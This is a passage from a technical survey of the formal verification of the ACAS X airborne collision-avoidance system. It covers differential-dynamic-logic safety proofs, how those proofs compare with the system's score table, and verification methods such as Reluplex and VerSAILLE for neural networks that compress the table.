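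Other researchers designed their own manoeuvres. In a roundabout manoeuvre, two aircraft on a collision course turn onto a circle, fly part of the way round it in the same direction and then resume their courses. The KeYmaera developers' overview *Case Study* includes a classical version that fails, a flaw they found with their verification tool. In 2009 Platzer and Clarke proved the safety of a version whose curves an aircraft can fly. Loos, Renshaw and Platzer followed in 2013 with controllers for any number of aircraft, including those that approach a manoeuvre without knowing that it is under way. Dowek, Muñoz and Carreño had meanwhile used PVS to verify their own system, KB3D.

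In all this work the researchers chose the manoeuvre, so they could pick one they knew how to prove safe. The designers of ACAS X had goals other than proof. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the system with FAA funding while it was still in development. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports the study's largest check of the ACAS X table.

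### How the score table works

The optimiser that fills the table treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model in which each action leads to each possible next situation with a known probability. The designers supply the probabilities that the two aircraft will climb, descend or turn over the next moment, with and without an advisory. The score of an advisory a in a situation s is then

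score(s, a) = reward(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max score(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that can come next, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there. The reward is minus the penalty, which is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an advisory.

The small penalties strongly affect what the table recommends. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory. The table will then recommend the advisory only where it cuts the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point. Early in an encounter it will often recommend nothing, or something mild, because there is still time to do more. A theorem about collisions has no such trade-off, and this difference later caused most of the disagreement between the table and the proof.

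The table has two parts, which the software consults in turn. The first part covers the horizontal geometry, with 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, or 698,819 points in all. The software uses it to estimate how soon the aircraft will be in horizontal conflict. The second part has 38,053,125 points and covers that time together with the height difference, the two climb rates and the previous advisory. The software interpolates between grid points. It may then adjust the result with "online scores", which allow for factors left out of the optimisation, such as the ground or an intruder that also has ACAS X.

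KeYmaera cannot handle tens of millions of table entries directly, so Jeannin and colleagues left the table out of the theorem. They worked out a formula for the situations in which a given advisory is safe, proved the formula correct, and then compared it with the table's recommendation at every grid point.

### The pilot and the other aircraft

ACAS X has 16 advisories, and each sets a limit on vertical speed. "Climb 1,500" means climb at 1,500 ft/min or faster, and "Do Not Climb" means keep the climb rate at zero or below. The model represents an advisory by two values, the limit u and a direction w, which is 1 if the pilot must stay above the limit and −1 if the pilot must stay below it.

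The pilot model comes from the designers of ACAS X. The pilot takes up to five seconds to react to an advisory, then changes the vertical speed at g/4 (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) or more until it meets the advised limit. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, the pilot takes up to three seconds to react and changes the vertical speed at g/3 or more. During the delay the pilot may do the wrong thing. In the 2015 comparison, this means accelerating up or down at up to g/3.

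The other aircraft, called the intruder, has a much simpler model. It flies in a straight line at a constant speed and climb rate. The aircraft with ACAS X also flies straight when seen from above, and changes only its vertical speed.

These assumptions reduce the problem from three dimensions to two. Viewed from above, the intruder moves in a straight line relative to the first aircraft. If that line passes more than 500 ft to one side, no near mid-air collision can occur at any height. If it passes n feet to the side, with n below 500, the horizontal conflict lasts while the intruder is within √(500² − n²) feet of the closest point. For a line that passes 300 ft away, this distance is 400 ft, so the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a radius of 400 ft instead of 500 ft. The proof therefore only has to cover a vertical plane. KeYmaera checked this reduction in 17 steps.

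### The safe region and its proof

A pilot who does the minimum to comply with an advisory to climb follows a parabola while changing vertical speed at g/4, then a straight line at the advised rate. The forbidden zone around the aircraft is shaped like a hockey puck, extending 500 ft to each side and 100 ft up and down. If an intruder stays below or beside the puck along this minimal path, it will also stay outside the puck of any pilot who complies more energetically, because that pilot will be higher.

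Let r be the horizontal distance, s the closing speed and h the intruder's height above the first aircraft. Let n(t) be the height that the minimal path has gained after t seconds. The safe region L is the condition that, at every time t ≥ 0,

|r − st| > 500 or w(h − n(t)) < −100.

The theorem, without some conditions on the signs of constants, is

The safety theorem for ACAS X advisories can be written in differential dynamic logic as: L → [((?true ∪ (w := ±1; u := ∗; ?L)); a := ∗; {r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a & wv ≥ wu ∨ wa ≥ g/4})*] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100). If condition L holds at the start, the two aircraft always remain more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically. Here r is the horizontal distance between them, h is the intruder's height relative to the aircraft receiving the advisory, and s is the constant speed at which the horizontal distance closes.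 That aircraft has vertical velocity v relative to the intruder and vertical acceleration a. The system can repeatedly keep the current advisory or issue a new one that satisfies L. An advisory requires a vertical velocity of at least u when w = 1, or at most u when w = −1. The pilot may choose any acceleration, provided that the aircraft either already complies with the advisory or is accelerating in the required direction at g/4 or more.

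The notation u := ∗ means that u can take any value. In each round the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one that passes the test L. The pilot then picks any acceleration a. The condition after the & requires that the climb rate v, measured relative to the intruder, has reached the advised limit or is moving towards it at g/4 or more. The KeYmaera version uses symbols in place of 500, 100 and g/4, so the theorem holds for other values too.

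The region L also serves as an invariant. If the intruder is clear of the minimal path at every future moment, then one second later it is still clear of the rest of that path. A pilot who has done more than the minimum has only increased the margin.

The delay makes a large difference to the region. Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who reacts at once and does the minimum is 100 ft higher after 5.5 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is at least 4,900 ft away. With a three-second delay, the model allows the pilot to push downwards at g/3 for all three seconds, so the theorem covers this response even though few pilots would dive when told to climb. The aircraft is then 48 ft lower and sinking at 32 ft/s, and does not reach 100 ft above its starting height until 17 seconds after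 the advisory. The required distance grows to about 14,100 ft.

"Clear of Conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is needed, requires separate treatment because it gives no instruction to follow. ACAS X can issue an advisory every second, so the model treats "Clear of Conflict" as safe if some advisory issued one second later would still be safe, even if the pilot maneuvers badly during that second.

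The condition L refers to every future time, which makes it convenient for proofs but unusable for checking billions of cases. Jeannin and colleagues also described the region's boundary with a handful of inequalities, one for each piece traced by the corners and edges of the puck. They proved in KeYmaera that the two versions agree. For immediate reactions, the safety proof took 310 steps and the proof of agreement took 749. For delayed reactions, they took 1,835 and 2,118.

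Transferring the safety theorem to the second version was tedious, because the two formulas agree only under the conditions on the constants, and the prover's usual rule for swapping equal formulas does not allow conditions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses an extension of dL that can compare two programs, which reduces this step from more than 200 proof commands to 16. The new proof relies on the same assumptions about the aircraft and pilots as the old one.

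### Comparing the region with the table

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, reports the first comparison, a small one covering 4,461,600 head-on situations in run 12, the July 2014 version of the table. The recommended advisory failed the test in 44,306 of them, about 1 percent. Another advisory would have passed in 32,782 of these, and in the other 11,524 the intruder was too close for any advisory to help.

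For run 13, the team checked all 648,591,384,375 combinations of grid values in the table's two parts, apart from one recent advisory for encounters with several aircraft. A combination is a counterexample if the recommended advisory fails the test and another advisory would pass.

| Result | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |
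| Safe, or no advisory passes | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |

The 97.7 percent in the second row includes every point where no advisory passes the test. Some of those points are situations that end in a collision whatever the pilot does, so the figure is not a safety rate.

The journal version counts the two groups separately. It restricts the test to the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous message was "Clear of Conflict". With the same three-second delay and acceleration of g/3, it finds about 15 billion counterexamples (roughly 8 percent) and 11.6 billion points where no advisory passes (roughly 6 percent). The theorem proves the advisory safe at the remaining 86 percent.

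These percentages are not probabilities for a real flight, because the grid is finer where the designers expected danger. Its steps in height are 50 ft when the aircraft are within 400 ft of each other, and the last step is 4,000 ft. The grid also includes aircraft that are already flying apart and combinations of speeds that hardly ever occur.

The small difference between the columns is also misleading, because a lower number of counterexamples can go with a worse situation. The slow pilot produces fewer counterexamples partly because a point counts as one only if a better advisory exists. When the pilot reacts late, there are more points where no advisory would help, and these are not counted.

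The comparison itself has no machine-checked proof. KeYmaera checked the formula, but for the journal version an ordinary Julia program applied the formula to the table, running for about eight days on 10 computers with 48 cores each. The result therefore depends on that program being correct. This matters less for the counterexamples, because a person can check each one by hand.

### An advisory that causes a near collision

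In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft above, and the aircraft are closing horizontally at 180 ft/s. The first aircraft climbs at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s) and the intruder descends at the same rate. They are closest horizontally after 4,000 / 180 = 22.2 seconds.

If neither pilot acts, the first aircraft climbs 50 × 22.2 = 1,111 ft in that time. The intruder descends by the same amount, to 89 ft above the first aircraft's starting height, so they pass about 1,020 ft apart vertically. Their heights cross after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 ft apart horizontally.

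The table recommends "Do Not Climb". A pilot who obeys at once and slows the climb at g/4 comes level after 6.2 seconds, having gained

50² / (2 · g/4) ≈ 155.5 ft.

The intruder is still descending towards 89 ft. After 20.9 seconds it passes through exactly the height at which the first aircraft has levelled off, 240 ft away horizontally. At the closest point, slightly later, the vertical distance is about 67 ft, well inside the 100 ft limit. The advisory has caused a near mid-air collision between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other comfortably.

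Jeannin and colleagues traced the behaviour mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of the time to horizontal conflict. Such an error could produce this advice because levelling off would have been right if the aircraft had been going to meet after about 12 seconds, when their heights cross. The developers began improving the estimate in response, which is the clearest effect of the proof on the design of ACAS X.

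Simulation can also find this kind of fault. The journal version describes a similar case with different numbers, where "Do Not Climb" again leads to a near collision, and reports that the ACAS X team had found that one independently by simulation. But the table comparison checks every grid point, so it does not depend on anyone having simulated the right encounter.

Many of the other counterexamples are less alarming. In one, the intruder is 1,000 ft above and only 150 ft away horizontally, descending at 3,000 ft/min, and ACAS X issues no advisory for one second. If the pilot begins to climb during that second and then obeys an instruction to descend, the two aircraft come within 484 ft horizontally and 99.84 ft vertically, about two inches less than the 100 ft limit. Another case starts with an aircraft climbing at 10,000 ft/min, four times the fastest climb in any ACAS X advisory. The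 team could not inspect all fifteen billion counterexamples, so it sorted them and turned some into test encounters for the full system.

The team also discussed with the developers how to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The optimiser could give a prohibitive score to advisories outside the regions. A separate check could replace an unsafe advisory just before it reaches the pilot, but this would add a component to the system. The regions could also become another online score, which would fit most easily into the existing software.

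### Advisories that can be corrected later

The full ACAS X system resolved many of the test encounters by changing its advice a few seconds later. The safe region does not allow for such changes. It covers only cases where the pilot could safely follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary. The designers told the team that the test was too strict for their purposes.

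For the journal version, Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a weaker condition. They call an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Suppose the first advisory is to climb. After a few seconds the aircraft is between a lowest position, which it reaches if the pilot responds as weakly as the advisory allows, and a highest one. The condition holds if the first few seconds are safe and either the strongest climb from the lowest position or the strongest descent from the highest one would then avoid the intruder. This proof also needs an upper limit on how hard the pilot responds, because an aircraft that has climbed sharply is difficult to send down again.

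The team repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of delay and acceleration. They found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples under the safeable test, compared with about 15 billion under the stricter test. So most of the original counterexamples reflected ACAS X's design choice to favor waiting before disturbing the pilot.

The remaining cases are more serious because a later advisory may come too late to help. In one, the aircraft receiving the advisory is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above it, descending at 3,000 ft/min. The advisory in the table is "maintain descent". The strongest descent available is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps gaining on the aircraft below it. The closing speed is only 90 ft/s, and the two stay in horizontal conflict for about seven seconds. An initial advisory to climb, or just not to descend, would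 have solved the problem.

Even this test can raise false alarms, because it fixes the follow-up advisory in advance, whereas ACAS X chooses it after seeing how the pilot has responded. Neither test has a proof that its conditions are necessary, so a point that fails may still be safe.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The most doubtful assumption in these proofs is probably that the intruder never changes course. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replace it with a game between two players. One player chooses the acceleration of the aircraft with ACAS X, and the other controls the intruder. They prove that the first player has a winning strategy, a way of choosing accelerations that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

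If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, the pilot who has to climb accelerates at g/4 + c in the proof. The intruder can cancel at most c of this, so the aircraft still accelerate apart at g/4 or more, and the old safe region works unchanged if all heights and speeds are relative to the intruder. This requires the climbing aircraft to be more agile than the intruder. Against an intruder that manoeuvres at g/4, its pilot needs g/2, twice what the standard pilot model expects.

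Under this strategy, the aircraft also keeps accelerating at c after reaching the advised rate, because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration. With c = g/4, ten seconds of this adds about 4,800 ft/min to the climb, nearly twice the rate of the strongest advisory, and no airline crew will fly like that. Later models in the same paper let the pilot use a lower estimate of c and revise it if the intruder exceeds it, which seems closer to what could happen in a cockpit.

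The theorem by Cleaveland and colleagues is also weaker than the earlier one by Jeannin and colleagues because it shows only that a safe response exists, and the pilot has to find it. The earlier theorem shows that every response that obeys the advisory is safe.

A separate model covers sideways manoeuvres. In it, the intruder may change the closing speed any number of times between zero and some maximum, but may not turn round and give chase. The safe region must work for every closing speed in that range, so it is smaller than it would be for a single fixed speed. This model covers only advisories that are safe for ever. The version that allows later corrections to an advisory lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically but not horizontally, and its proof takes 2,782 steps, against 163 for the simplest model in the paper.

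In 2017, Kouskoulas and colleagues instead proved correct a formula that checks whether two aircraft can come too close during a given sequence of vertical manoeuvres. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the formula's weakness is that one has to know the intruder's whole sequence of manoeuvres beforehand.

### What the proofs still leave out

The 2015 comparison had a long list of omissions, and later papers have dealt with some of them.

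| Left out in 2015 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Corrections by later advisories | New proof and new comparison with the table (2016) |
| Intruder that changes its climb rate | New proof, no new comparison (2021) |
| Intruder that turns or changes speed | New proof for a single lasting advisory, no new comparison (2021) |
| Turns by the aircraft with ACAS X | None in these papers |
| Sensor error | None in these papers |
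| Several intruders | None in these papers |
| Online scores for the ground and for coordination | None in these papers |
| Situations between grid points | None in these papers |

The 2021 models only partly cover an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system. They allow it to climb or descend within certain limits, as it would if its pilot followed an advisory, but they leave out the messages by which two systems agree on opposite directions. ACAS X handles this coordination with online scores, and the comparison covered only the table.

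Sensor error is a larger gap, because ACAS X is designed to allow for it, while the comparison assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft. Adding a margin for each error, as the proofs for ground robots do, would shrink the safe regions and probably increase the number of points where no advisory passes the test.

The situations the table receives almost never lie exactly on a grid point, and interpolating between points can recommend an advisory that is the best choice at none of them. Suppose that at one point the scores are −1 for "climb", −9 for "descend" and −3 for "do not climb", and at the next point −9, −1 and −3. Halfway between them the scores are −5, −5 and −3, so "do not climb" has the highest score, although it does not at either point. The theorem's safe regions are valid everywhere, but someone still has to show that no unsafe advisory can have the highest score anywhere inside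 a cell.

In 2015 the team planned to address this by marking a cell as suspect if the same advisory was unsafe somewhere in the cell and the best choice somewhere in it, even at a different point, and then dividing suspect cells into smaller ones. The journal version still lists the problem as future work and describes its comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The problem is harder to avoid when engineers compress the table into a neural network, which has no grid points to check.

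## Checks on neural-network collision avoiders

A neural network computes its advice from a formula with fixed coefficients, so it gives an answer for every situation, including those between the grid points of a table. Researchers proposed networks for ACAS X to save memory. The optimiser for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores for turning advisories alone. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a table already thinned out by a factor of 180, which still has 120 million grid points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft computers are often old designs that have perhaps 120 MB available, and certifying newer hardware is slow and expensive.

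Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, but even a 100 MB tree gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB, but it required an unusual training method. The best and second-best scores often lie close together, so a small error can swap them. The team therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another look better. When the table advised a turn, the resulting network gave the same advisory 90 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 percent after ordinary training. In simulation it performed better than the table on most measures, apparently because it smooths out the jumps between grid points.

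None of the networks in this section is installed in airliners, which carry TCAS II. Researchers trained them on early prototype tables, or on simplified systems that they built because parts of ACAS X were not public. A fault in one network is evidence about that network and the compression method, but does not show that certified equipment has the same fault.

### How Reluplex checks a network

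The best-known test case is a set of 45 networks for the ACAS Xu prototype, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as input. It returns a score for "Clear of Conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Between its inputs and outputs, the network has 300 neurons in six layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

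If each neuron's state is fixed as active (positive sum) or inactive (negative sum), the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then determine whether any input in a given region leads to a given output. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to consider most of these combinations.

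The tool searches a region of inputs for a counterexample, meaning an input that violates the property. If it rules out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the region.

The paper illustrates the search with a toy network that has one input x and two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. The question is whether the output can be 0.5 or more when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero, sets the output to 0.5 and then repairs the equations that no longer balance. At one point the first neuron has an output of 0.5 but an input of 0, which is impossible for a ReLU. The algorithm allows this temporarily, then raises the neuron's input to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 as well. All the constraints now hold, so the output can be 0.5, and the search ends without guessing which neurons are active.

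The tool would answer "no" if asked whether the same output can be 1.5. Since x is never negative, the second neuron's sum is never positive, so that neuron is always off. The output then equals x, which is at most 1. Bounds like these also determine the state of many neurons in larger networks.

When repairs and bounds are not enough, Reluplex splits the problem. It assumes that one neuron is active and searches, then assumes it is inactive and searches again. Katz, Barrett and colleagues split on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it, and splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest. The worst-case running time is still exponential. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

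They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The main results were as follows, with total running times.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "Clear of Conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "Clear of Conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
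| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "Clear of Conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Both proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "Clear of Conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

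The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just ordered a turn may rank "Clear of Conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real defect, in which the network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so its proofs give a slightly weaker guarantee than those from a proof assistant.

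### From single outputs to whole encounters

These are open-loop checks, which test properties of one network output at one moment. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

A network can satisfy the rule that it never gives "Clear of Conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and still allow a near mid-air collision. Suppose two aircraft fly head-on at 600 ft/s each, and the network orders one of them to make a strong turn of 3 degrees per second when they are 6,000 ft apart. They pass each other five seconds later, when the turn has moved that aircraft only about 390 ft to the side, which counts as a near mid-air collision. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would also satisfy the rule, while the aircraft flew almost straight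 ahead.

A closed-loop check has to include how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer built two research systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, VerticalCAS for climb and descent advisories and HorizontalCAS for turn advisories. Their method divides all possible situations into small cells. For each cell, a tool such as Reluplex finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The method then uses the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. The analysis starts from the cells where the intruder is still far away and repeats these steps. If it never reaches a cell containing a near mid-air collision, no encounter in the model ends in one.

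Both systems passed as long as the aircraft accelerated and turned within certain limits. The proofs failed when the limits were too wide, but Julian and Kochenderfer could restore safety by adjusting the scores in flight, or by lowering the penalty for alerts so the system warned earlier.

Each step of this analysis overestimates where the aircraft can be, so a proof may fail only because the cells are too large. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed networks for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the aircraft are always at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

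That proof assumes fixed speeds of 186 and 142 ft/s, an intruder that never turns and a drone that turns at exactly the advised rate. If both turn rates can be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation falls to 819 ft. At 0.2 degrees per second it is 475 ft, below the 500 ft limit, so the proof fails. Real turn rates surely vary by more than that. The original table did worse in the same analysis, with 781 ft, 410 ft and 280 ft.

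Irfan and colleagues also checked the networks on their own, testing whether the advice stays the same throughout regions where the table gives a single answer. For most networks it did in more than 95 percent of the sampled volume, but for one it did in only 67 percent. The closed-loop proof still succeeded, so a network can fail this open-loop check and still keep aircraft apart. Presumably the stray advice did no harm where it occurred, or later advice corrected it.

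Worst-case analysis ignores probability. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a single very unlikely pattern of accelerations is enough for such an analysis to classify a system as unsafe. This strictness is appropriate for a proof, but a failed proof gives no estimate of risk.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

The 45 original ACAS Xu networks faced a harder closed-loop test because they cover a wide range of speeds. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove them safe under generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

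The method works backwards from every possible near mid-air collision, divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the network there to see whether it would have given the advisory in question. It repeats this until no earlier situation is possible or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active. A path that leads back that far is an encounter that ended in a near mid-air collision even though the system was active from the moment the aircraft came within range.

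Bak and Tran round the network's inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. The method then only has to run the network, which it can do for a network of any size or type. A proof applies only to the system with rounding, so the researchers replay any collision they find on the original networks to see whether it happens there too.

The search usually found such collisions in less than a minute. In one, the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid the collision. In another, the intruder is overtaking from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the network orders a turn back into the path and creates a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In the "Do Not Climb" case, the ACAS X table's advice also created a collision.

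Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. They succeeded when the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, with a proof that took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The result has limited practical use because 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises. They found a collision again at speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. The analysis also checks the aircraft's positions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in about half a second, so the analysis could miss a collision between checks.

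Collisions still occurred with slow intruders. In one encounter with an intruder at 390 ft/s, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The two numbers describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the change.

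Random simulation would have found some of these collisions. In 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch, or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. Nearly all these collisions involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. At equal altitude, the fastest protected aircraft to collide in simulation flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s.

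### Using a proved envelope to check a network

The open-loop check takes relatively little computation but has to test the right property. The closed-loop check includes the motion but often covers only a few seconds or fixed speeds. A proved control envelope offers a way to combine the two checks, because it already contains the conclusions of a proof about motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) develop this idea into a method called VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

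Suppose a neural network replaces the controller of the braking car. It reads the speed v and the distance d and outputs an acceleration. VerSAILLE checks whether any v and d that satisfy the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd make the network output an acceleration outside the envelope.

At 20 m/s, with the numbers used before, the car needs 33.3 m to stop and may accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 m away. A network output of 2 m/s² at 35 m is therefore a counterexample, while the same output at 40 m is allowed. The output at 30 m doesn't matter, because a car that has obeyed the envelope cannot be travelling at 20 m/s that close to the obstacle.

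If no counterexample exists, the network always stays inside the envelope, and the existing dL proof covers it for a journey of any length, even though the method never calculates where the car will be after a minute or an hour. KeYmaera X checks the proof about motion, a network solver checks the network, and a theorem by Teuber and colleagues connects the two results. The solver is therefore part of the trusted base.

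The formula for "inside the envelope" comes from ModelPlex, a tool that also generates runtime monitors. The formula usually contains squares and products, but network solvers accept only linear inequalities, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic. It encloses each curve in the formula between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing solver. It also divides the inputs into regions so that the solver explores each one only once. For the aircraft networks, a simple rewriting of the formula can produce up to 39 trillion problems, while Mosaic produces about 19,000.

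The straight pieces are approximations, so some of the counterexamples are false. To remove these, Mosaic works in a small region around each counterexample where no neuron changes state. There the whole network is a single linear function, which Mosaic substitutes into the exact formula. The resulting arithmetic problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, which is three for the aircraft networks. Mosaic therefore raises no false alarms about whether a network stays inside the envelope.

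### Eight networks for vertical advisories

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to neural networks for VerticalCAS, using the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues as the envelope. Each previous advisory has its own network of 270 neurons in six layers. The check covers intruders in level flight at height differences up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of the protected aircraft up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft are in horizontal conflict.

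| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Climb | Safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do Not Descend | Safe | None | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
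| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

A counterexample region is a set of inputs over which the network acts as one linear function and gives an unsafe advisory for at least some of them. The number of these regions does not show how often the network fails in flight, because they differ in size. In one case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network changes the advisory to a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that they could have avoided.

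Some of the regions are probably less serious, because the network check used an envelope that accepts an advisory only if the pilot could safely follow it forever. Jeannin and colleagues found that most of the 15 billion counterexamples in the ACAS X table disappeared under a less strict test that allowed for later corrections.

The two "safe" results also have limits, because Teuber and colleagues left out "Clear of Conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues had done in their first comparison with the table. The check therefore omits the ninth network, which runs when the previous message was "Clear of Conflict", and does not test whether any of the other eight withdraws an alert too early. This is a considerable gap, since such a system gives "Clear of Conflict" for most of a flight.

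A safe result for one network does not make the whole system safe, because the system switches networks as its advisories change. If the "Do Not Climb" network orders a descent at 1,500 ft/min, the network for that advisory takes over a second later, and that network has the most counterexample regions of all. A partial search with intruders that climb or descend also found counterexamples for the two networks with safe results.

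Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved VerticalCAS networks safe against level intruders. Their result need not contradict the table, because their networks were smaller and the two methods cover different situations. Reachability analysis starts with aircraft that are far apart and considers only the situations that the networks' advisories can lead to. VerSAILLE checks every situation inside the envelope, including some that the networks might never bring about. This stricter test is needed for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the encounter began.

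The same paper includes a controller that steers an airship in changing wind. On average it performed very well in trials, but the check proved it unsafe in large parts of its range because rare sequences of gusts could make it fail.

### The limits of scale

These networks, with 270 neurons, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report in *Vehicle* that specialised solvers have verified networks with up to millions of neurons, while proof assistants alone have managed a few hundred. Checks of very large networks usually cover only a tiny neighbourhood of one input, for example whether slight changes to one image alter its label, whereas collision avoidance needs an answer for all inputs at once. Teuber and colleagues found that comparable work on such questions had reached 100 neurons.

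Planners in recent robots and cars can have millions of parameters. Bak and Tran's rounding method works regardless of the network's size, but the number of cases multiplies with every input, so it can't handle a planner that reads camera images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex solver to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

A yearly competition is a fair guide to what closed-loop tools can do. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which five tools attempted 12 problems. The cruise-control problem has a network with five layers of 20 neurons, and the car must keep its distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The tool CORA proved this in three seconds. In the VerticalCAS problem, the intruder is about 130 ft below a descending aircraft, and the two must stay 100 ft apart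 in height for ten seconds. Assuming the worst permitted response by the pilot, CORA proved this for the slowest of four descent rates and found violations for the other three. For a spacecraft-docking network with 512 neurons and a time horizon of 40 seconds, CORA's estimate of the possible positions grew too large to be useful, so it gave no answer.

One way around the problem is to verify a small network that follows the large one's plans. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) use a large planner to propose a path and train a small network, usually with two layers of eight neurons, to keep the vehicle on it. A checker computes all the positions the vehicle could reach over the next 100 steps, given limits on its starting position and on disturbances. If none of them touches an obstacle and the vehicle ends at its goal,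 the path goes into a library. During operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library.

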